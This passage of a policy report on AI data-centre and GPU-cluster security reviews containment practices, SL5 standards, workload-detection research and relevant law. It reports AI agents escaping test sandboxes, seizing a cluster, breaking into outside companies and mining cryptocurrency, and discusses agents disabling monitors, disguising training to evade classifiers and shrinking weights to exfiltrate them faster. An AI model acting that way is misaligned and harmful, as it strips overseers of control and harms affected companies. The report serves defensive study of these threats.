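| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Rebuild from trusted copies; replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Tell every company whose systems the agent used, even if it was not the final target |

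Two steps under the first practice are especially relevant to GPU clusters. The agencies advise developers to look for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored, and to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A developer that accepts this can't rely on any single barrier.

None of the first practice's ten steps mentions a limit on the number of GPUs an agent may use or approval for individual jobs. The closest recommendation is that senior leaders should be satisfied with the risks before a training run, test or deployment starts or resumes. One risk assessment can cover many runs, so this check is much broader than having a second person approve one large job.

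The sixth practice addresses OpenAI's mistake in June, when on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. The agencies want developers to decide in advance when to shut agents down. The Vanguard USA reports that the conditions include monitors that fail or show signs of tampering. An agent would then gain little by disabling its monitor.

They also caution against relying only on AI systems to supervise other AI systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to depend almost entirely on AI for this supervision because there is far too much data for people to read. Quotas and permissions have an advantage here because they work without anyone having to interpret what the agent is doing.

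Writing in TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the layers to monitor leave out identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts. The criticism is reasonable for rented clusters, where a request to start a job reaches the control plane as the action of an account. The practices do cover access rights and revoking credentials, so the gap is mainly in monitoring.

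The same article points out that a developer is told to revoke only credentials under its own control. That seems unavoidable, because OpenAI could not have cancelled Hugging Face's keys itself. But the victim then has to find out quickly which keys an agent took, so notifying affected companies is more urgent than its place near the end of the list suggests.

### Repairs and the incidents they would have stopped

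OpenAI's first repairs show why one or two controls may not be enough. The package store it rebuilt in early July still offered a route to the internet, and agents used it as soon as cyber tests resumed. The reporting system OpenAI introduced in September may help staff recognise the next warning earlier, but it doesn't restrict agents.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and revoked stolen credentials. TechRadar reports that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures for the break-ins its July audit revealed. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the test machines on the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A network closed by default would have protected outsiders despite the misunderstanding.

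The table below matches the main incidents in the previous two sections with the control most likely to have interrupted each one. These matches are judgements based on public accounts, and a determined agent or intruder might have found another way.

| Incident | Control most likely to have interrupted it | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | A package store with no connection to the internet | Agents leave one another notes in the store |
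| Agents use a Modal customer's container | A login for the customer's service | Agents find another exposed service |
| Agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters | Narrower permissions for each server, then admission control | Agents run code on the first servers |
| Agents take over an OpenAI cluster | A package store outside the cluster, with no credentials for it | Agents control the store's own server |
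| Anthropic's models break into outside companies | Restricted outbound network | Models attack other machines inside the test |
| ROME mines cryptocurrency | Restricted outbound network | The agent misuses its GPUs in a way that needs no connection |
| Intruder gains cluster-admin rights in Wiz's case | Admission control | Theft of one application's data |
| Thieves use stolen model keys | A spending limit on each key | Smaller losses |
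| Strangers run jobs on exposed Ray clusters | A login, and no access from the internet | Intruders use a stolen login |
| Intruders mine on European supercomputers | Short-lived credentials | Intruders act while a credential is valid |
| Staff mine on research supercomputers | Comparison of jobs with approved projects | Mining hidden inside an approved job |
| ByteDance's intern disrupts training | A colleague's review of changes to the code | The reviewer misses the change |

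Human approval for large jobs doesn't appear in the middle column. None of these accounts describes an agent openly asking for a large number of GPUs, and the agents that caused the most damage needed very little computing power. Approval mainly defends against events that haven't yet been publicly reported, such as an agent starting an unauthorised training run or many copies of a model. A developer with limited time should probably fix permissions and outbound connections first.

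### The cost to research

Researchers may object that these checks would slow them down and that most of their experiments are small and harmless. Google exempts some early work from its usual code review to avoid the delay.

Most of the nine checks are automatic and should add little delay to each job. Human approval is the exception, and the staff time it takes depends almost entirely on how large a job must be to need it. Suppose each of the 450 researchers in the earlier invented example, together with their agents, submits ten jobs per day. If a colleague spent five minutes on each of the 4,500 requests, the reviews would take 375 hours, or the full working day of about 47 people. If only the largest 1% of jobs needed approval, the reviews would take less than four hours.

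Having fewer requests to approve would also improve the reviews, because people who approve hundreds a day soon stop reading them. Approval need not leave any GPUs idle, since a large job usually waits in the queue anyway and a colleague can examine it then.

These numbers are invented, and there is little public evidence on how much research time such checks take. A developer could measure this fairly easily by recording how long jobs wait for approval and how many legitimate requests the checks refuse. It could then raise any threshold that causes long delays without catching anything.

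A restricted network probably causes more daily irritation, because programmers constantly download new packages. Emergency measures can be even more disruptive. When ConnectWise disabled its compromised connections, its customers temporarily could not back up or restore data, and had to authorise the service again when it returned. Saul warns that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker, for example when stopping an agent corrupts the work of other systems.

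This is a good reason to decide in advance who may stop a training run and how to save its latest checkpoint first. The people on call at OpenAI in June would have found the decision easier if they had known that stopping the test would lose a few hours of work and that somebody senior had already accepted that loss.

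## Security standards written for AI data centres

A developer that sets up all of these checks may still have no accepted way to prove to a customer, an insurer or a government that its rented clusters are secure. Companies normally rely on a published standard for this, but most standards in use were written before frontier AI clusters existed.

### What the ordinary standards cover

The most detailed of these standards is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, which many private companies also use. It groups the controls into families, such as access control and personnel security, and leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain commands, but each organisation chooses which ones. An AI developer could therefore comply with that control without requiring a second person to approve copying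 model weights.

An overlay adapts a general set of security controls to a particular kind of system. NIST has written one, SP 800-234, for scientific supercomputers. It is based on a reference design with four zones, for access, management, computing and storage. These closely match the login nodes, control plane, GPU servers and storage of a GPU cluster, so much of the overlay should be usable for GPU clusters too. NIST is also working on overlays for AI systems, but does not require organisations to use them.

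ISO 27001 and SOC 2, the certificates that many neoclouds hold, are less technical and mainly concern a company's procedures.

In July 2026 NIST published a draft on how AI data centres differ from supercomputers. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, conclude that no established security standards exist specifically for AI data centres. They consider threats to firmware, including BMC firmware, among the most significant. A customer with full access to a bare metal server may be able to plant malicious code in its boot firmware, where the code can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson also classify AI agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

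The draft mainly lists threats, with brief suggestions for each. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project. The public could comment until 25 September, so the text may still change.

### What they miss in an AI cluster

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a cluster that trains frontier models. The foundation found that the standards work well for the systems they were designed for, which did not include AI training, and identified six main gaps.

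| Area | Why the ordinary standards fall short |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | They concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the building, while most training traffic runs between GPUs, often with nowhere to inspect it |
| Management systems | Control of the BMCs, firmware updates or job scheduling can spread to the whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | The owner has to trust many more components, and few vendors make them, so buyers have little influence |
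| Checkpoints | A file that engineers keep for recovery is also a portable copy of the model |
| Detection and response | Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a job wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security | Few standards outside classified work adequately address the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off |

Two of the cases described earlier support this list. The ClusterMAX testers found a single key that opened every node of a cluster, and the intruders at Fireworks AI reached unfinished models. Both weaknesses were already known and easy to understand, so a company could have prevented them under SP 800-53 by filling in the standard's blanks with AI clusters in mind.

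The foundation therefore recommends keeping SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay. Until someone writes one, it advises operators to treat checkpoint storage and the management network as their most sensitive systems, and to plan for incidents such as stolen weights or a poisoned checkpoint.

Its analysis assumes a data centre with one owner and one tenant, but few of the rented clusters in this field are set up that way. When more companies are involved, their interests can conflict. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want to protect their machines from both. For example, an operator that inspects jobs for malicious code may see things the model's owner wants to hide.

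### The SL5 standard

In March 2026, the task force that Thiergart co-leads published the first draft of a much stricter overlay, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It contains 43 controls in 10 families, aimed at SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. The task force wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

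The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Of its 43 controls, eleven concern systems and communications, and nine concern the supply chain. None deals specifically with BMCs or the management network, so a developer would have to take rules for them from existing high-security standards, which the task force plans to incorporate later.

The draft describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main intended user is a developer whose models can do most AI research. Such a developer would earn more from internal research than from selling access to its models, so isolating the models would cost it less.

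The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, including researchers' offices, as long as they all follow the same rules. The inner layer consists of "weight enclaves", which contain the protected models and any system that needs their weights to train them, run them or study how they work.

An enclave runs only code that somebody has tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers must not program there interactively. Experiments that AI models write themselves run on confined machines in the outer network, where code does not need a full human review.

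This is a stricter version of the admission control described earlier, because the AI chips themselves check the signature. An agent with a stolen administrator login should be unable to start a new program on the GPUs that hold the weights, though it might misuse one that was already signed. The draft also calls for protection against attackers who leak data by combining several approved operations. Current chips cannot prevent such attacks.

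In the outer network, an agent could still waste GPU time on unauthorised work, although mining like ROME's would earn nothing without an internet connection. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specific to such models. They expect the defences against states to address much of the threat from a misaligned model too.

Data still has to enter from outside, and it first goes to a separate staging area. Software there screens it for poisoned training data and hidden instructions, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. If a malicious instruction got through, it would reach models that do sensitive research, so the rules on what those models may do would be very important.

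### Limiting the bandwidth out of an enclave

The hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. This works because the weights of a frontier model are very large, while the text it produces is small. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 megabits per second:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 160,000 seconds ≈ 44 hours

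The table below shows the time at other speeds. The fastest speed is the lower figure that Patel and Nishball gave for one GPU's connection to the front-end network.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 11 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

A delay of 44 hours may not be long enough. In October, Chainstack took five days to notice its intruder. The draft does not set a speed, because the right one depends on the model's size and how quickly the developer expects to detect a theft.

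The developer can't set the limit below what its legitimate work needs. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each send out 50 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token, for a total of 2 million bytes, or 16 megabits, per second. At this limit, a thief would need about 12 days to copy the weights and would have to block all the legitimate output, which researchers would notice immediately. A thief who used only 5% of the link to avoid attention would need about 230 days. The limit therefore still depends on monitoring staff, but it gives them much more time to detect a theft.

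Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the legitimate traffic, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. A thief can also shrink the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This would cut the 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, and the copy would take 11 hours at 100 megabits per second.

The limit does not usefully protect small secrets, since a megabyte of training code would pass through the same link in less than a tenth of a second. Thiergart said in 2025 that algorithmic secrets were much harder to protect than weights, because they can be as short as a couple of lines of code. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the similar point that an employee could memorise an idea or pass it on in conversation, but could not do so with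 terabytes of weights.

The most serious objection is that the limit could prevent a developer from training one model at several sites. Each enclave must be in a single building, with no direct network link to another enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. The draft gives the speculative example of sites that exchange training updates once a day by courier. Microsoft, by contrast, connects data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train one model almost in real time, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The task force has asked for evidence on whether anyone could secure such long-distance links against attacks by a state, and for ideas on how to train without them.

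### Vetted staff and shielded buildings

Somebody with physical access could get around the bandwidth limit by carrying a drive out. The draft therefore assigns every staff position to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company interviews people at the top two levels, along with their references. It screens staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

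Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present. A vendor's technician needs an escort at all times, and staff log everything the technician does. Any two-person approval that involves the weights must include someone at the highest level. These rules are meant to prevent the situation in the earlier invented example, where 45 of the compute owners' staff could start a job alone on one of the three clusters.

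The buildings follow ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive for rooms where people handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling fully enclose the space, with no windows except where safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, power filters prevent information from leaking through the electricity supply, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. Racks that process protected models need their own shielding, which reduces the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion.

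A private company cannot search government records as a clearance investigator can, so the task force thinks it may need government help to vet people. The company's own security chief would certify the building, which is convenient but gives outsiders little assurance. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions.

### RAND's data centre for finished models

In 2024, RAND described SL5 as out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that companies could now build an SL5 facility with proven technology, provided it only runs models that are already trained. The two positions are compatible because a facility with one narrow purpose is much easier to secure than a whole research company.

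The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and controls traffic between them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. A diode that carries questions to a model, for example, cannot carry the weights back out. The model's answers still need an outgoing path, and the security of that path matters more than that of any other connection.

RAND also recommends formal methods for the most critical components. Engineers write down exactly what a component should do and prove mathematically that the design always does it, whereas ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Proofs become very difficult for large programs, which is one reason to give each component as few functions as possible. A proof doesn't cover threats left out of the specification, such as a technician who opens the server.

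RAND acknowledges that the design is unsuitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It cannot host training, and the fixed software rules out research in which people change the code every day. It would also be a poor fit for agents that need to browse the web or use other companies' services. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

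The SL5 standard covers more of a developer's work, since its enclaves also support training and research, but it depends on more technology that doesn't exist yet. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chipmakers don't promise to resist physical attacks. *TEE.fail* exploited both facts. A developer that wants better chips by 2028 has to persuade a vendor before the vendor finishes the design.

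Neither design has been through a field trial. RAND is still asking others to start detailed design and prototyping, and the SL5 standard is at version 0.1. Contributors to the standard include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though the acknowledgements state that being listed does not imply endorsement. Their agreement would be good evidence that the measures are sensible, but much weaker evidence that the measures would stop a state with a billion dollars. Testers could at least check some parts, for example by trying to send data out of an enclave faster than the limit allows.

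### What governments could do

IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for its four recommendations to Western governments:

- Develop a security standard for AI data centres, starting with current best practice and adding stricter levels later.
- Fund research on neglected defences, such as protecting chips against attackers who measure their power use or radio emissions.
- Set up a way for AI companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses.
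- Find out which components come from China and move production of the important ones to more trusted countries.

NIST's draft is a first step towards the standard. IAPS would begin with a baseline that most operators could meet, while the SL5 task force began at the top of the scale. Both approaches make sense, because a company can introduce better passwords in a few weeks but can't easily add a shielded enclosure to a data centre already full of servers. IAPS notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start.

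The case for government involvement is that a developer will probably spend less on preventing theft than the public would want, because a foreign state that steals its model also harms other companies and the country's security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calls this a market failure and wants the government to work with industry on security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

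Government experience is also a reason for caution. Foreign attackers often break into high-security government systems, as IAPS points out, even though those systems generally have vetted staff and strict rules already.

### Cost, research speed and neoclouds

The SL5 draft gives no estimate of what compliance would cost. The staffing rules alone would be expensive. A site that needs two fully vetted people on duty at all hours must employ at least nine (2 × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours each ≈ 8.4), before allowing for holidays or escorting visitors. The site would also need shielded racks, special construction and duplicate encryption devices from different suppliers.

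The effect on research could matter more than the financial cost. Researchers often find problems by changing code and immediately trying it on the model. In an enclave, somebody would have to test and sign each change first. Thiergart leads the effort, but said in 2025 that the compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies. She also said that US clearances take too long, that many important technical staff are not US citizens, and that few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

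The standard partly answers these objections. It allows offices far from the data centres, uses private vetting instead of government clearances, and lets much of the research take place outside the enclaves. A developer would also apply the rules only to the models it considers dangerous enough. But training and fine-tuning have to happen inside an enclave, and a developer in a close race would least want to slow those down. Many developers would probably delay the switch until a competitor had to make it too, or until they suffered a theft.

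Most neoclouds could not comply at their existing sites. All access to the SL5 Network must come from inside a protected area, so a provider could not manage the servers from its ordinary offices or connect them to the central software that runs its other clusters. Its technicians would need the highest level of vetting or a constant escort. Most of the neoclouds in the ClusterMAX tests did not follow security bulletins automatically, which is a far easier requirement.

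A neocloud would have a better chance of meeting the standard with a new building for a single developer. It would build the site and supply the machines but give up most of its usual remote access. A developer that rents from several owners would need such a site from every owner that holds a copy of the protected weights. The security chief of one neocloud, Fluidstack, is among the standard's named contributors, so at least some of these companies are taking an interest.

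### Where developers stand now

Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, which is still the best public estimate for the group as a whole. She thought the most advanced might be starting on some SL4 measures. In the same talk, she said model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, and a developer that allowed this had not fully reached even SL2.

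Developers have probably improved since then, but the events of July 2026 are a reason not to raise the estimate much. Agents at OpenAI gained full control of a Kubernetes cluster, partly by exploiting a published flaw, and a developer at SL3 should be able to withstand insiders with far more knowledge of its systems than the agents had. This is only indirect evidence about the security of the weights, since OpenAI may protect the servers that hold them much better than it protected that cluster.

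The most reasonable guess is that the leading developers are around SL3 on RAND's scale for their most important models and lower elsewhere. No frontier developer has published an independent assessment against that scale.

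## What compute providers can check and what the law asks of them

Frontier developers mostly assess their own security, so some researchers want the companies that rent out the machines to check part of it. This is a form of compute governance, which uses control over computing power to apply rules to AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others argued that computing power suits this purpose better than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, their size is easy to measure, and few companies make the chips. Suppliers can also refuse to provide chips, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread.

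*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a role in which compute providers would secure their machines, keep records of who used them, check what customers say about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks similarly identify customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Providers would keep most of their records private and give them to a government only when the law required it, for example when a customer started a very large training run.

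The proposal mainly defends against customers who break the rules. It helps against a stolen account or an AI agent acting without permission only if the misuse looks suspicious from the outside.

### What a provider can observe

Providers already collect much of the information they would need, because they use it for billing and maintenance. The table below is based on Heim and colleagues' survey of large and small providers.

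| Information | Examples | What it can reveal | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment card, internet addresses | Who is renting | Much of it, yes |
| Billing | Type and number of GPUs, hours rented | The most computing a customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Whether many servers are working on one job | Partly, by changing the job and losing speed |
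| Server | Activity of each GPU and its memory | The kind and amount of work, more precisely | Partly, again at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | Exactly what the job does | Providers normally don't inspect it |

Identity checks are most useful before a rental starts. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers investigate the few customers who want enough machines to train a frontier model, including who ultimately owns each customer. Such checks would also hinder an AI agent that tried to rent GPUs. But they don't stop an intruder with a stolen key, since the key's owner has already passed the checks.

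With billing data, the provider can estimate the largest job a customer could have run. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting:

operations = GPUs × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Until January 2025, US rules required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days to reach that number, at 34% of peak speed. If an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the answer is lower:

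10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 38,000 GPUs

The result depends on the chip version and the number format, and the provider knows only the chip version for certain. Either way, very few customers rent that many GPUs, so those who do are easy to identify.

The same formula shows why a reporting threshold does little against unapproved jobs. The agent in the earlier invented example took 64 GPUs, which would need about 146 years at 34% of peak speed to reach 10²⁶ operations.

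### Recognising a job from the GPU's readings

To find out what a customer is doing, as well as how much computation they use, a provider has to look at how the machines behave. Training a model leaves a different trace from running a finished one (inference). Both involve a forward pass through the model, but training adds a backward pass to work out how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as processing the same text in inference.

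Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether this difference is visible in readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide. They recorded nine of these readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. They also built a classifier, a program that sorts the readings into training and other work, and it was right 98.2% of the time.

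In 421 of the runs, the researchers tried to disguise training, for example by slowing it down, mixing it with inference or making it resemble cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed some of these disguises completely. After the researchers added disguised examples to its training data, it recognised new disguises 92.2% of the time on average. It did worst against an evader who had studied its previous version, detecting between 43% and 87% of the training.

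When disguised training ran on several GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, because the traffic between the GPUs was another clue. But these tests used at most eight GPUs, so applying the result to a frontier training run on thousands of them is an extrapolation. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours international limits on AI training, so he has a reason to hope that monitoring works. He and Tajdari have published their programs and invited others to defeat the classifier.

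Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. This one detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs that customers say are not training, and 100 of them secretly are. The classifier would correctly flag about 99 jobs and wrongly flag about 303:

99 ÷ (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

Three in four alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high if an alarm triggers a report to a regulator. A provider could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more hidden training.

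On a rented cluster, the larger problem is that the customer may control the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a customer cannot alter the server's main operating system, but customers on bare metal usually have root and can. They acknowledge that their method needs hardware that protects and signs the readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write that even NVIDIA's H100 has no tamper-proof record of its own use.

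### Measuring from outside the server

A provider can also measure a GPU's power with its own equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded five seconds at a time, at 10 million measurements per second, while the GPU ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From 930 of these recordings, their classifier learned to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

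The researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier caught at least 99% of it for three of the four disguises, even when its training data did not include that disguise. For the fourth, which mixed inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, detection ranged from 48% to 88%. It rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule that checks for a brief dip in power as the weights change.

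LoRA is a way of adjusting a finished model, so this weakness matters more for detecting a thief who is adapting a stolen model than for finding a secret frontier training run. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

The customer cannot forge these readings from software, which is their main advantage over NVIDIA's own. But somebody has to install and protect a probe on every GPU, or on a sample of them. A landlord or provider could do this more easily than a regulator because it already has physical access. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU, and a server with eight may be harder to read.

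Monfared and colleagues tried to build a system that works without trusting either the server or the GPU. It sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers. In one test, the GPU has to keep a large block of random data in its memory and answer a question about it at an unpredictable moment. A slow answer suggests somebody moved the data elsewhere to make room for other work. On a T4, a small GPU from 2018, answers to another type of puzzle took longer while a language model was running, and a larger model caused a longer delay.

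These puzzles can show that a GPU is busy, but not what it is running, and some use a lot of power. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proof.

None of the three methods can show whether anyone approved a job. When a developer rents GPUs for training, readings that look like training are expected, so an agent's secret training run would not stand out. Mining might, and Rahman and Tajdari's data include 36 mining runs. But they looked for training hidden among other work, not for mining hidden inside training, as ROME's was. A provider would need to test that case separately before relying on a classifier to find it.

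### Inspecting work that the provider can't see

Confidential computing limits what the provider can inspect, because it hides the customer's programs and data. The NVIDIA driver that reports the GPU's readings also runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine. The provider can still see the bill, the power draw and the volume of network traffic. But if it suspects an agent of misusing a protected machine, it may have to choose between switching the machine off and accepting the customer's explanation.

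Researchers have proposed ways to check certain facts about a job while keeping the rest secret. In the simplest, the protected hardware signs a statement about one property of the job, such as which safety test a developer ran or how much computing the job used. The provider or a regulator sees only that statement. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024, but nobody had fully tested it in ordinary commercial use.

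Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a more ambitious design for countries that don't trust each other. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer declares all its large jobs and keeps records of them.
2. A small, secure cluster that both sides trust repeats randomly chosen parts of those jobs, and checks that the results match.
3. Power meters in the main data centre measure how much computing took place in total.
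4. If the declared jobs account for that total, little computing power is left over for an undeclared one.

The last two steps resemble comparing a provider's meter with the scheduler's records, but the repeated samples make it harder to lie about what the declared jobs were. The inspectors would see the results of the checks but not the model. However, their trusted cluster would have to handle parts of the model, so its security would be critical.

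The design still has serious gaps. Estimating computation from power use requires a good model of how efficiently each job runs, and a developer could overstate its declared work to hide other computation. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around such checks until much more research is done. They also had in mind projects that use thousands of chips for months, so an agent's use of eight GPUs overnight would probably be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

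Three of the six approaches need no new technology, because they depend on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Whistleblowers could be useful against misuse by administrators, since colleagues may notice things that meters don't record.

### US federal rules on customers and chips

The United States came closest to a compute-based reporting system under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to report large training runs and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model.

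President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The customer-identification proposal kept part of its legal basis because it also drew on a 2021 order about malicious foreign use of cloud services, but the proposal is not binding. Heim and colleagues had already pointed out that it applied only to foreign customers. American developers would have reported on themselves, and providers would not have checked their reports.

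Since then, the US government has concentrated on keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department did not treat renting out computing power as an export at the time, and cloud companies had relied on that position for nearly twenty years. The bill would let the department require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations.

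The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule that tightened controls on remote access itself, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A rule of this kind can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Because Congress has not yet passed the bill meant to give the department clearer powers, affected companies may have grounds to challenge the rule in court.

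NVIDIA reportedly goes further than the law requires by refusing to sell chips to buyers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies. If Congress passes the act, Asian cloud companies may have to verify their customers and obtain licences, according to a JPMorgan analysis cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

Export licences can also include security conditions. Since October 2024, foreign data centre operators have been able to apply for a general authorisation to receive controlled chips. Applicants must describe their physical security, cybersecurity and customer screening. In January 2026, the Commerce Department made the recipient's security procedures one of the conditions for selling certain chips to China. These rules bind the exporter and the recipient, and are meant to prevent smuggling and access by barred customers. An operator could comply with them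 and still give an AI agent full control of a cluster.

Another federal programme, the Justice Department's Data Security Program, has more bearing on who may be an administrator. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises data centre developers to check whether their suppliers, employees or investors could give countries of concern access to data the programme covers. The programme can therefore restrict who maintains a system, but it mainly protects large collections of sensitive personal data and some government data rather than model weights.

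The law firm WilmerHale also recommends that operators disable remote access by default and require approval, time limits and logging wherever they allow it. This is sensible, but federal law does not generally require it. The firm suggests that owners, operators, cloud providers and tenants specify in their contracts who handles such tasks, including who approves access and who may suspend it.

### European, British and state laws

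The EU AI Act puts its main security duty on the developer, which it calls the "provider" of a model. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

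The act does not define adequate protection, but a voluntary code of practice gives details. Developers that sign it commit to defend against insider threats, which under the code include models that copy out their own weights or carry out sabotage. They should restrict and monitor access to unreleased weights, and report a serious security breach within five days. A developer that rents its infrastructure remains responsible for it, so it would have to pass many of these requirements on to its providers by contract.

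NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies directly to cloud operators and commercial data centres, including those that only house other companies' servers. It doesn't treat a company's in-house data centre as a separate service. Member states had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but several were late.

A more detailed EU regulation under NIS2 has the clearest rules on administrators of any of these laws. Cloud and data centre companies must restrict each administrator's rights as far as possible, review access rights regularly, use strong authentication such as a second factor, and have separate accounts for administrative work. A permanent key that opened every server without a password, like the one in the ClusterMAX tests, would be very hard to reconcile with these rules.

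In the UK, network security regulations from 2018 already cover the larger cloud companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. It would therefore cover landlords that own no servers. Most of the new duties depend on further regulations, so they would not start as soon as the bill became law.

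Two US states regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. They must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally escapes their oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets rules for cloud operators or data centre landlords.

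### Which duties reach administrators and agents

The table shows whom each rule binds, and whether it covers the two main concerns on a rented cluster.

| Rule | Status | Binds | Administrator access | Unapproved jobs by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification proposal | Proposed January 2024 | Cloud operators | No | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not by the Senate as of 17 November 2026 | Mainly cloud operators | No | No |
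| US rule on remote access to chips | Issued 16 November 2026 | Companies offering remote access to controlled chips | Only through limits on who gets access | Not specifically |
| US chip export conditions | In force | Exporters and recipients | Through general security plans | Not specifically |
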